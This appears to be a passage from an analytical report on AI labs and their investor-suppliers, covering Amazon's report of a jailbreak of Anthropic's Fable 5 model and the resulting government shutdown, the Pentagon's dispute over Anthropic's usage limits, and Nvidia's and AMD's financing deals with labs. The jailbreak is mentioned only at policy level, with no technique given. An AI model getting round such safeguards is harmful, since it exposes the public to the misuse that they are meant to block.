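Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks reached an impasse two days later. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after users lost access.

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The lab also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, faster notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's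 "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Anthropic had a strong reason to settle because it was preparing to go public. Semafor observed that a company would struggle to do that at a valuation near $1 trillion while a key product was off the market.

Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal would score each one on four criteria:

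- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow;
- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how little skill and effort it takes to use;
- how easily someone could find out about it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first. With an agreed scale, the finding might not have led to export controls in about a day. The scale would also give three of Anthropic's shareholders a regular part in judging the lab's safety failures. They have the expertise, but they would also gain if the scale rated most jailbreaks as minor, so a government would be wise to have its own testers check the scores.

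The way the government acted may also discourage future warnings. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the export letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers that Congress never designed for models people use over the internet. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that labs might become less open with the government. Suppliers might too, since an executive who has seen a bug report lead to the shutdown of a lab's best product may be slower to warn the government next time, especially if the executive's company owns part of the lab.

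### Why Amazon spoke up

Amazon may have acted as a responsible shareholder, at its own expense. It may also, or instead, have wanted to hurt a competitor or to please a government that is one of its customers.

Jassy does not appear to be a director of Anthropic, although some reports call him one. This matters because directors owe a company loyalty and normally have to keep its secrets. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that Amazon's non-voting shares cannot elect a director, and Jassy is not among the seven directors named in Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart updated in May 2026.

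Amazon had a lot to lose. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Amazon held 14.6% of the company after the November share sale, and a stake of that size would lose about $1.4 billion for every 1% fall in Anthropic's value. The actual damage was probably modest. During the ban, FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimated that in a bad case Anthropic would be worth about $627 billion in 90 days. After the ban ended, its bad-case estimate was about $720 billion, a difference of about $14 billion for a 14.6% stake. Its median forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. Amazon still recorded a $50.5 billion gain on its Anthropic stock for the quarter that included the ban, according to AllMind.

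But Jassy may not have expected to risk that much. A company that reports a security flaw usually expects the developer to fix it, and nobody had seen the government use export controls to shut down a widely used AI model before. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he foresaw the outcome, but thought he almost certainly knew about the bad feeling between Anthropic and the administration. By the decision rule set out earlier, a report that seems likely to cost the supplier little money is much easier to make than one that might destroy the value of its investment.

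Amazon also stood to gain from a fix, because it runs one of the world's largest collections of computers and its customers suffer when hackers get better tools. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. Amazon had also told Anthropic about the jailbreak, which it would have had less reason to do if it mainly wanted to damage a rival.

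The weakest explanation is that Amazon was acting as a competitor. Amazon sells its own AI models and has invested in OpenAI, but its stake in Anthropic is much larger, and Anthropic rents a great deal of computing from it. Amazon also lost a product, because it sold Fable 5 on its own cloud. A short ban probably could not have won it enough customers to make up for these losses.

The case that Amazon was trying to please the government is stronger. Politico's unnamed source said that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and Amazon said in a statement that such requests were common. White House staff then encouraged Jassy to take the matter to Bessent. Amazon sells computing to many federal agencies, so it would have found it awkward to withhold a security problem from a senior official who wanted to hear about it.

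The most likely explanation is that Amazon treated the jailbreak as an ordinary security matter to raise with an important customer, and the administration did the rest. If so, the episode tells us little about whether a large shareholder would speak up when it expected to lose billions. A few facts would help to settle the question:

- When did Amazon tell Anthropic, and how long did it give the lab to respond before Jassy spoke to officials? Security researchers often allow a developer weeks or months.
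- Did Jassy ask Bessent for a fix, a withdrawal or nothing in particular?
- Did the government request the tests, or did Amazon run them on its own initiative?
- Does Amazon test and report on OpenAI's models, and its own, in the same way?
- Who were the other callers? If they included rival labs, competition may have shaped the government's response even if it didn't motivate Amazon.

The stake may also have made the warning more persuasive. Officials would have good reason to doubt a rival who called Fable 5 dangerous, but Amazon partly owned the company it was accusing. Suppliers that invest in AI labs may therefore speak up less often than other companies but have more influence when they do.

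### The limits Anthropic would not drop

The Pentagon dispute had begun months earlier. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage limits and accept "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, based mostly on undisputed facts.

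Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either ban.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems, for example through sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The judge later pointed out that this would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security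 rather than a threat to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and a ban on defence contractors doing business with the company. A formal notice followed on 4 March. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other models by mid-June.

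Anthropic was blacklisted for keeping a safety commitment. It told the court that the blacklisting put hundreds of millions of dollars of near-term revenue at risk and could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, according to AllMind's *Anthropic takes US government to court*.

### What the ban threatened to do to suppliers

The California court described Hegseth's February ban as covering any business with Anthropic, even business that had nothing to do with the military. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are defence contractors and share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Oracle. Taken literally, the ban would have forced them either to give up their Pentagon work or to stop renting computers to Anthropic and reselling Claude. Anthropic could have lost most of its compute without a government order to shut anything down.

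The formal designation was narrower. It kept Claude out of the military's own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, which left the companies free to deal with Anthropic otherwise. They quickly said so in public:

| Company | Position in early 2026 | Later dealings with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Said its lawyers had concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon; asked the California court to block the designation temporarily | Bought $1 billion of shares in November |
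| Google | Said Claude would stay available for work unrelated to defence | Committed up to $40 billion in April |
| Amazon | Said cloud customers could keep using Claude outside Pentagon work | Kept supplying compute; reported the Fable 5 jailbreak in June |
| Nvidia | Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped for a settlement but said failure wouldn't be the end of the world | Bought $10 billion of shares in November |

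Microsoft went furthest, arguing in its court brief that contractors like itself would have to rework products at short notice. The others were more cautious, at least under their own names. In the separate case Anthropic brought in Washington, none of the four had filed its own brief by mid-April, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Some Google employees filed one in a personal capacity, together with OpenAI staff.

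The companies' trade associations were bolder, and TechNet and three others supported Anthropic in March and again in April (TechNet, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner*, 2026). A joint brief lets a company object without naming itself to an angry customer. According to the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the institute was the only outside group that backed the government in that case.

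The suppliers were mainly defending their freedom to trade with Anthropic rather than Anthropic's two limits. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. In May, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among seven companies that agreed to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

Owning part of Anthropic probably made the suppliers more willing to stand by it. Four companies share the $9 billion cloud contract over several years, and even the full amount is small next to the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic. A company with no stake might well have dropped the lab. A supplier's stake can therefore help a lab keep a safety commitment when the pressure to abandon it comes from outside. But a government also buys computing for civilian agencies, reviews mergers and decides which chips companies may export, and that leverage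 could still lead a supplier to drop the lab.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it, which is why some sources describe the litigation as over and others as continuing.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of the case on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. Officials had also given up their main argument, that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude inside military systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models. Lin also ruled that the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic went beyond what the law allowed.

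But on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

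AllMind describes the case as terminated in August, but only the California case was. In October, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case there. They had not decided by 20 November, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026), but Morse expects them to agree to rehear it. The California ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided against Anthropic.

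For suppliers, the two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can keep renting compute to Anthropic, owning its shares and selling Claude to most customers, while the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems.

### Pressing a lab through its suppliers

In March the suppliers stood to lose a large customer and part of their investment because of the ban. In June the government had no dispute with the suppliers. Most of the public defence of Fable 5 came from security and policy experts, and Google and Microsoft became involved later, when Anthropic started work on the shared scale for jailbreaks. An investor-supplier seems most likely to defend a lab when an attack on the lab also threatens the supplier.

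The government influenced Anthropic through its suppliers in two different ways. The contractor ban threatened to make suppliers choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic as customers. In the Fable 5 case, officials used what Amazon had learned by testing the model, then gave their orders directly to Anthropic. Suppliers have less reason to resist giving officials information than to resist a ban, because sharing information doesn't threaten their business.

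In February the government wanted Anthropic to remove limits that the lab considered essential, but in June it wanted stronger safeguards. A rule that let officials cut off a reckless lab's compute could also let them punish a cautious one. Anthropic said in June that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Neither the February ban nor the June letter came from such a process.

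The Washington ruling could also discourage suppliers from setting conditions. Heim and colleagues suggested that cloud companies write safety terms into their contracts, but the appeals court has now let the Pentagon exclude a company partly because of its contractual limits. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision troubling and warns of uncertainty for contractors. Amazon and Google are CCIA members. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A cloud company would have to consider that risk before selling the Pentagon an AI service under a contract that banned its use for autonomous weapons.

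## Nvidia's and AMD's share deals with their customers

Nvidia sells chips, directly or through cloud companies, to nearly every frontier lab. By summer 2026 it also owned shares in three competing labs and had promised up to $105 billion to help one of them, OpenAI, rent a data centre. AMD, its smaller competitor, instead offers its own shares to labs that buy enough of its chips.

### What Nvidia owns

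Nvidia had equity investments of $99 billion when its quarter ended on 26 July 2026, and had promised to invest another $25 billion (Nvidia, 2026). A year earlier, its holdings were worth about $7 billion (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years*). Some of the increase came from sharp rises in share prices. Nvidia's Intel stake, for example, cost $5 billion and was worth $30 billion by the end of June.

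| Company | Business | Nvidia's investment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier lab | $30 billion, February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Frontier lab | $10 billion of shares in the November 2026 placement |
| SpaceX | Owns the lab xAI and rents out compute | Stake worth $21 billion at the end of June 2026 |
| CoreWeave | Cloud company | $2 billion in January 2026, on top of earlier purchases |
| Nebius | Cloud company | $2 billion, March 2026 |
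| Intel | Chip designer and manufacturer | Stake worth $30 billion at the end of June 2026 |
| SB Energy | Data-centre and power developer | $1.5 billion, announced in August 2026 |

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to 25 October, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period of 2025 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It spent about $15.7 billion of that in the last three months, down from an average of about $21 billion a quarter over the previous two.

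Nvidia's stake in OpenAI is small compared with Microsoft's. At OpenAI's valuation of roughly $852 billion, a $30 billion stake is about 3.5% of the company. If Nvidia refused to supply OpenAI with chips for three months, and this reduced Nvidia's sales by $10 billion and OpenAI's value by 10%, Nvidia would lose $7.5 billion of profit on the chips, at its 75% gross margin, and $3 billion on its shares. The shares would account for less than a third of Nvidia's loss, compared with nearly two thirds of Microsoft's in a similar example.

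Nvidia reported "certain supply constraints" in July, so if it refused to sell chips to a lab, for now it could probably sell most of them elsewhere, perhaps to Anthropic or SpaceX, in which it also owns shares. Refusing a lab would cost Nvidia much more in a slump, when it had spare chips and the labs were struggling.

A threat by Nvidia to sell its shares in other companies would be weaker. In July, short-term restrictions on selling covered $36.9 billion of the $47.7 billion that Nvidia held in publicly traded companies. It held roughly another $48 billion in private companies, whose shares have no ready market.

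### From $100 billion for OpenAI to a guarantee in Ohio

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a non-binding letter of intent under which OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would invest a total of up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt was deployed.

If Nvidia had paid in equal instalments, it would have invested $10 billion per gigawatt. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, estimated that Nvidia collects around $35 billion of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. For each gigawatt, OpenAI would therefore have paid Nvidia $35 billion and got $10 billion back in exchange for shares. At a 75% margin, the hardware would have cost Nvidia less than $9 billion to make, leaving it with about $16 billion in cash and a bigger stake in OpenAI.

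Under that plan, if OpenAI had stopped installing chips for six months, it would have waited six months longer for its next $10 billion. In February 2026, Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares in a $110 billion funding round, reportedly without linking the money to deployment. This was better for safety because OpenAI could build more slowly without losing any of the investment.

Nvidia next committed to backstop a data centre for OpenAI on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the campus, called PORTS-Pike, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders wanted a stronger company to back the lease.

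| Date in 2026 | Size of Nvidia's guarantee | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Up to $250 billion, in talks | The whole campus |
| 14 August | Under $120 billion, proposed | About half the campus, with a decision on the rest later |
| 17 August | Up to $105 billion, signed | 4.25 gigawatts, with an option on roughly 3.8 more |

According to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026), the July figure came from The Wall Street Journal, which also reported talks about $350 billion of finance for the chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during trading after the news. Three weeks later the guarantee was less than half the size. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, thinks the fall in the share price caused the cut, and the Journal reported that Nvidia made the change to address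 investors' concerns about risk.

Within weeks, therefore, shareholders had limited a supplier's commitment to a lab. They did it to protect their money. They may have only postponed the larger commitment, because Nvidia can still extend its support to the rest of the campus at any time.

In return, Nvidia became the exclusive provider of AI computing at the site and agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, in which OpenAI already held a stake (Nvidia, 2026). Huang expects each generation of systems there to bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in sales, according to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026). If he is right, sales from one generation would exceed the most Nvidia could have to pay under the guarantee.

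### Who pays if OpenAI cannot

The guarantee works in stages:

1. OpenAI misses payments on a lease, or becomes insolvent and defaults.
2. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same price. If it can't, it tries to sell the site.
3. Nvidia pays the difference between a minimum value set for the lease and whatever SB Energy recovers. Across all the leases it can't pay more than $105 billion.
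4. OpenAI then owes Nvidia everything that Nvidia has paid.

Suppose the minimum value for one of the campus's nine phases is $12 billion, and SB Energy finds a new tenant whose lease is worth $9 billion. Nvidia pays the $3 billion difference, and OpenAI then owes Nvidia that amount. But as State of AI points out, if OpenAI couldn't pay its rent, it probably can't repay Nvidia either. OpenAI's promise to repay matters only if it recovers or has assets left to sell.

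Press accounts disagree about what Nvidia is guaranteeing. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares the arrangement to the guarantee behind a car lease, where someone promises that the car will keep a certain value. State of AI calls it a guarantee of OpenAI's rent. Both are partly right, because Nvidia owes nothing while OpenAI pays its rent, and if OpenAI stops, the amount Nvidia owes depends on what the site is worth to someone else. Nvidia says the guarantee covers defined parts of the lease and power payments.

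Nvidia isn't yet exposed to most of this. Each guarantee generally starts with the lease it covers, and Nvidia expects the first phase to be ready in its 2029 financial year, which begins early in 2028. The guaranteed amount then shrinks as OpenAI pays rent, and the guarantees also end if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, said in November that the support would apply only once financing, land, power and compute purchases were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

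As of late October, Nvidia could owe up to $118 billion on its guarantees but had paid nothing on them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The Ohio deal makes up $105 billion of this. Nvidia's other guarantees rose from $3.5 billion in July to about $13 billion in October.

The $105 billion is a worst case, and the likely loss depends on who else would want the site. Huang argues that other labs, cloud companies or businesses could take it over because Nvidia's systems can run almost any AI work. State of AI objects that the event most likely to bankrupt OpenAI is a collapse in demand for AI, which would also leave few tenants to replace it. That seems right if demand falls across the industry. The campus would also be very large for a new tenant, since its first half would have more than twice the capacity of OpenAI's whole computing fleet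 at the end of 2025. But if OpenAI failed because of its own mistakes while its rivals prospered, they might want a finished site with power. Land and grid connections also hold their value much longer than chips, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The guarantee gives Nvidia a stronger reason to keep OpenAI solvent. It strongly discourages a supplier check that might bankrupt OpenAI, but has little effect on a mild one. Suppose that in 2030 the guarantee covers $60 billion of leases and SB Energy would recover half of this after a default, leaving Nvidia to pay $30 billion. A check that raised the chance of default by 5 percentage points would cost Nvidia an expected $1.5 billion under the guarantee, half of the $3 billion it would lose on its OpenAI shares if OpenAI's value fell by 10%. A check that raised the chance by 50 points would cost an expected $15 billion.

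The problem is worse at the campus because OpenAI has agreed to use only Nvidia's computing there, apart from some exceptions that neither company has published. If Nvidia refused to sell it more chips, OpenAI couldn't easily fill the buildings with AMD's. It might then stop paying rent on the empty space, and Nvidia would have to cover the shortfall.

But Nvidia would gain from inexpensive precautions that made insolvency less likely, as Broadcom would at Anthropic. The arrangement may also help with compute governance, because for up to 20 years a regulator would know where the chips were, who made nearly all of them and who was using them.

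### Nvidia's four roles at CoreWeave

CoreWeave, which rents Nvidia's chips to labs including OpenAI, shows how many jobs one chip company can do for a customer.

Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave and has owned part of the company since 2023. Investors were wary when CoreWeave went public in March 2025, and Nvidia helped complete the offering by ordering $250 million of shares. It bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave stock in January 2026.

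Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032, under a contract with an initial value of $6.3 billion. If CoreWeave opens a data centre and customers take only 80% of it, Nvidia has to buy the rest, within the contract's terms. CoreWeave borrows heavily, often with the chips as security, and the agreement reassures its lenders that a very rich company will pay for some of the unused capacity even in a bad year.

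In 2025 OpenAI signed contracts to buy up to $22.4 billion of computing from CoreWeave, and it received $350 million of CoreWeave stock with the first. CoreWeave buys chips from Nvidia, which owns part of both companies.

In principle, Nvidia's backstop makes it easier for CoreWeave to act against a lab. If CoreWeave suspended OpenAI and couldn't find another customer, it might be able to limit its losses by selling the unused capacity to Nvidia, an option that ordinary cloud companies can't count on. But the $6.3 billion backstop equals only 28% of the value of the OpenAI contracts, and Nvidia might dispute whether it covers capacity that CoreWeave emptied by choice. CoreWeave would also have strong reason not to anger Nvidia, which supplies its chips and owns shares in OpenAI.

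In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia turned this sort of promise into a wider programme by signing agreements, typically for six years, with several cloud companies. The companies buy Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia commits to rent computing from them. They can stop serving Nvidia at any time if another customer will pay more, and Nvidia's commitment falls as other customers use the capacity. In some cases Nvidia also gets a share of what those customers pay. Its commitments totalled $36 billion in July and, according to Kress, $32 billion in October.

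These agreements could make compute easier to trace. Nvidia can't calculate its share of the revenue without knowing at least how much capacity outside customers have rented. It could also ask every cloud company in the programme to check customers' identities or report very large training runs, which would reach many small providers at once. Nvidia describes the programme's prices and capacity but mentions no such requirement.

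### How AMD pays its customers in shares

AMD has far fewer AI customers than Nvidia and needs to give labs a reason to switch. Its warrant lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, equal to about a tenth of the shares outstanding in October 2025. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it buys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, starting with the first gigawatt, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026. AMD's share price must also reach targets that rise to $600 for the last stage, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones.

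For a worked example, assume six equal tranches, one for each gigawatt, and $20 billion of AMD hardware in each:

1. OpenAI buys a gigawatt of chips for $20 billion.
2. AMD's shares reach the target for that tranche, say $200, and OpenAI meets its other milestones.
3. OpenAI pays one cent each for 26.7 million shares, about $267,000 in total.
4. It now holds shares worth $5.3 billion, which it can keep or sell to help pay for the chips.

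The reward grows with AMD's share price:

| AMD's share price | Value of one tranche | Discount on $20 billion of chips |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $5.3 billion | 27% |
| $400 | $10.7 billion | 53% |
| $600 | $16.0 billion | 80% |

At $600 a share, all six tranches would be worth $96 billion. AMD could offer this partly because investors liked the deal so much that its shares rose about 24% on the day of the announcement, to around $204. Existing shareholders can gain even after AMD gives away a tenth of the company, as long as OpenAI's business raises the value of the rest by enough.

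The warrant gives OpenAI more reason to move quickly as the October 2030 expiry approaches, because OpenAI loses any shares it hasn't earned by then. A short delay early on costs it little, since it can still earn the same shares later. If it had planned to sell those shares to pay for chips, it might have to borrow $5.3 billion for six months, which would cost about $240 million at 9% interest.

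If OpenAI finishes its first gigawatt at the end of 2026, it will have to install another about every nine months to complete the other five before the warrant expires. If it then paused for even a few weeks and didn't catch up, it would lose the last tranche, which is worth $16 billion at $600 a share. That would give OpenAI a strong reason to keep building through the summer of 2030, even if its safety team objected.

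OpenAI could reduce the problem by building faster in the early years, when a delay costs less. As with Amazon's capacity targets for Anthropic, it could also hold back a finished model without losing any shares. But the share-price targets give OpenAI a reason to avoid announcing a slowdown. If it said it was slowing down because its models had become dangerous, investors might sell AMD's stock, and OpenAI could miss a target even after buying all the chips.

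The warrant reduces what AMD's shareholders would lose if AMD refused to supply OpenAI. If AMD sells a gigawatt of chips for $20 billion at a 50% margin, it earns $10 billion but gives OpenAI shares worth $5.3 billion at a price of $200 each. AMD's shareholders gain a net $4.7 billion from the sale, so they lose only that amount if it doesn't happen. In practice, AMD would also lose its best advertisement to other labs, and its share price would probably fall.

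Once OpenAI exercises the warrant, it holds ordinary voting shares in AMD, its supplier. A stake of around 9% wouldn't give OpenAI control, but it would make OpenAI one of the larger shareholders in a company that might one day have to decide whether to refuse to sell it chips.

#### Meta's version

AMD made a very similar deal with Meta in February 2026. Meta agreed to buy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and can earn the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, with share-price targets that rise to $600.

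For a company like Meta, whose advertising business earns enough to pay for chips without selling AMD's shares, a warrant on the same terms works mostly as a discount. Losing a tranche would disappoint Meta's shareholders. OpenAI spends more than it earns and may need the money from each tranche to keep buying chips, so losing one could also disrupt its plans for paying other suppliers.

If both labs earned all their shares, AMD would have issued 320 million, and the two competitors would together own about a sixth of AMD. AMD has also bought shares in a third lab, Anthropic, as part of their supply deal.

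Nvidia seldom has to give customers shares to win business, as AMD does. Labs and cloud companies need Nvidia's chips and financial support so badly that they give it shares instead. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia received warrants to buy stock in public companies, and it valued those warrants at $824 million. A lab that can realistically use AMD's chips instead depends less on Nvidia, which is good for competition but weakens any limits Nvidia might try to impose on the lab.

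### Are suppliers paying for their own sales?

Critics of circular financing make several complaints, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

James Kisner of Water Tower Research told Osmonbekov that a cynic could accuse Nvidia of "just generating their own demand" for its chips. Fortune called the Ohio campus a test of whether AI can bring in enough outside revenue to justify spending that the industry itself finances.

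Most of the demand for Nvidia's products doesn't come from money it has invested in other companies' shares. Its revenue for the nine months to October was $293.6 billion, which is the first-half figure plus the $115.8 billion it reported for the third quarter. Even if all of the $58.1 billion it spent on shares had come back as chip orders, those orders would account for only 20% of that revenue. The actual proportion must be lower, because Nvidia also invested in companies that buy few of its chips, such as makers of optical parts.

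This calculation leaves out the borrowing that these deals make possible. Shares help a lab to borrow, and a guarantee can persuade lenders to finance a much bigger project without Nvidia spending anything now. The full Ohio campus would cost more than $500 billion including chips, according to Dina. Once the site starts buying systems, the proportion of Nvidia's revenue that depends on its support could grow well beyond 20%.

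The dependence is probably greatest outside the big cloud companies. Smaller clouds, AI labs, businesses and governments accounted for $40.3 billion of Nvidia's $89.0 billion data-centre revenue in the July quarter. Nvidia says AI clouds and model makers currently can't get the long-term contracts and investment-grade finance they need, but it expects the largest cloud companies to keep securing their own sites. It also estimates that one "AI research and deployment company" generated a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia doesn't name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in those words.

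A second complaint is that in a downturn Nvidia would both sell fewer chips and lose money on its investments. Kisner called the company "double exposed". Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, has called Nvidia's investments overreaching, according to Dina. Lucent, which made telephone equipment, took a similar risk in the late 1990s. It lent billions to its customers, and many of them failed when the telecoms boom ended.

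Nvidia's market value fell from about $5.4 trillion in mid-August 2026, when its shares traded near $225, to $3.7 trillion by 18 November. AI shares fell generally that autumn, but Nvidia had also ousted Huang, so the sell-off can't explain the whole drop. Nvidia's gains on shares in other companies had already shrunk, from $15.9 billion in the quarter to April to $7.8 billion in the next quarter and $1.8 billion in the quarter to October. The last figure included a $1 billion loss on private holdings. The worst of the fall in AI shares came after that quarter ended, so any larger losses will appear in Nvidia's next results.

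Shared losses are a real danger, but Nvidia can afford them for now. It earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter. If its holdings were still worth $99 billion and lost half their value, it would lose $49.5 billion, less than that quarter's profit. The bigger risk is that a collapse in AI demand would cut Nvidia's profits just as the guarantees came due.

Nvidia's defenders say that this is ordinary vendor finance. Car and aircraft makers have helped customers pay for decades, because a good customer may be short of cash. Huang answered the charge of circular financing in Ohio by saying that OpenAI would pay the lease. Kress said on the November earnings call that when Nvidia finances customers' data centres, finding the right projects takes a lot of work. Investors who believe in the boom can also point to Nvidia's forecast, reported by Fortune (2026) in August, that its sales would rise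 by 70% in its 2028 financial year, which would make today's guarantees look small by comparison.

Events in November also suggested that investors other than suppliers still wanted to fund AI. Anthropic's public offering, held during the sell-off, raised about three and a half times as much as its seven suppliers invested alongside it. OpenAI's case is less reassuring because it needed Nvidia's credit to lease its largest site.

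In August, Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with several large financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from other investors for AI infrastructure. The financiers would judge the projects independently, but Nvidia may promise to cover part of a project's value. An independent lender might be a better check than Nvidia on a lab's business plan, because it doesn't profit from selling the chips. But like a shareholder, it would bear little of any harm to outsiders.

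The most important safety complaint about these deals is that they pressure labs to keep spending. AMD's warrant does this openly, as Nvidia's original plan for OpenAI would have. Nvidia's share purchases and the Ohio guarantee do it less directly, by letting a lab take on bigger commitments than lenders would otherwise support. OpenAI then has to earn enough to pay for them.

Nvidia's defenders see faster building as a benefit. In *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, Rooprai and Bautzer (2026) describe Nvidia's financing as a strategy that helps drive demand, and Nvidia says that a lack of capital could delay its customers. Without Nvidia's support, OpenAI would probably build the Ohio site more slowly, build less of it or pay more. People who want AI's benefits sooner will welcome the help, but anyone who thinks labs are already moving too fast to test their models properly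 should see the faster building as a drawback, even if every lease is paid in full.

### Has Nvidia ever asked for safety in return?

Nvidia's published terms attach conditions to its support. In Ohio, Nvidia required near-exclusive use of its own systems. The guarantee applies to each building only once SB Energy has it ready for service, and OpenAI can end Nvidia's support by improving its credit. Kress mentioned the customer's strength, its plans and the data centre's needs as factors in deciding which customers' data centres Nvidia finances.

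None of these conditions concerns how safely a customer develops AI. As Nvidia describes it, the Ohio guarantee doesn't require OpenAI to test its models, protect them from theft or report on large training runs, and misconduct isn't among the events that end it. Nvidia says only that its promised share purchases depend on "certain contingencies", which could include a safety condition, though it doesn't mention one. AMD's announced milestones for OpenAI and Meta are technical and commercial.

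Export controls require Nvidia to screen some chip buyers. This legal duty covers who gets the chips and where they go, and it doesn't depend on how an American lab behaves. There is no well-known case of Nvidia refusing or delaying chip sales to a frontier lab because it thought the lab was being reckless. A private warning or an unpublished contract clause might exist, so the lack of a public case is weaker evidence than a full set of contracts would be.

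Nvidia may not see safety as its job, and it has fair reasons not to write detailed rules for model testing. It can't observe what a lab trains, and a lab that resented its demands could buy more from Google or AMD. If Nvidia began judging its customers' research, it would also draw complaints that it was favouring the labs it had invested in. These reasons are less convincing when applied to basic security, which would protect Nvidia's own investment. Nvidia could require OpenAI to let an outside firm inspect its defences against theft, which would cost very little compared with a $105 billion guarantee.

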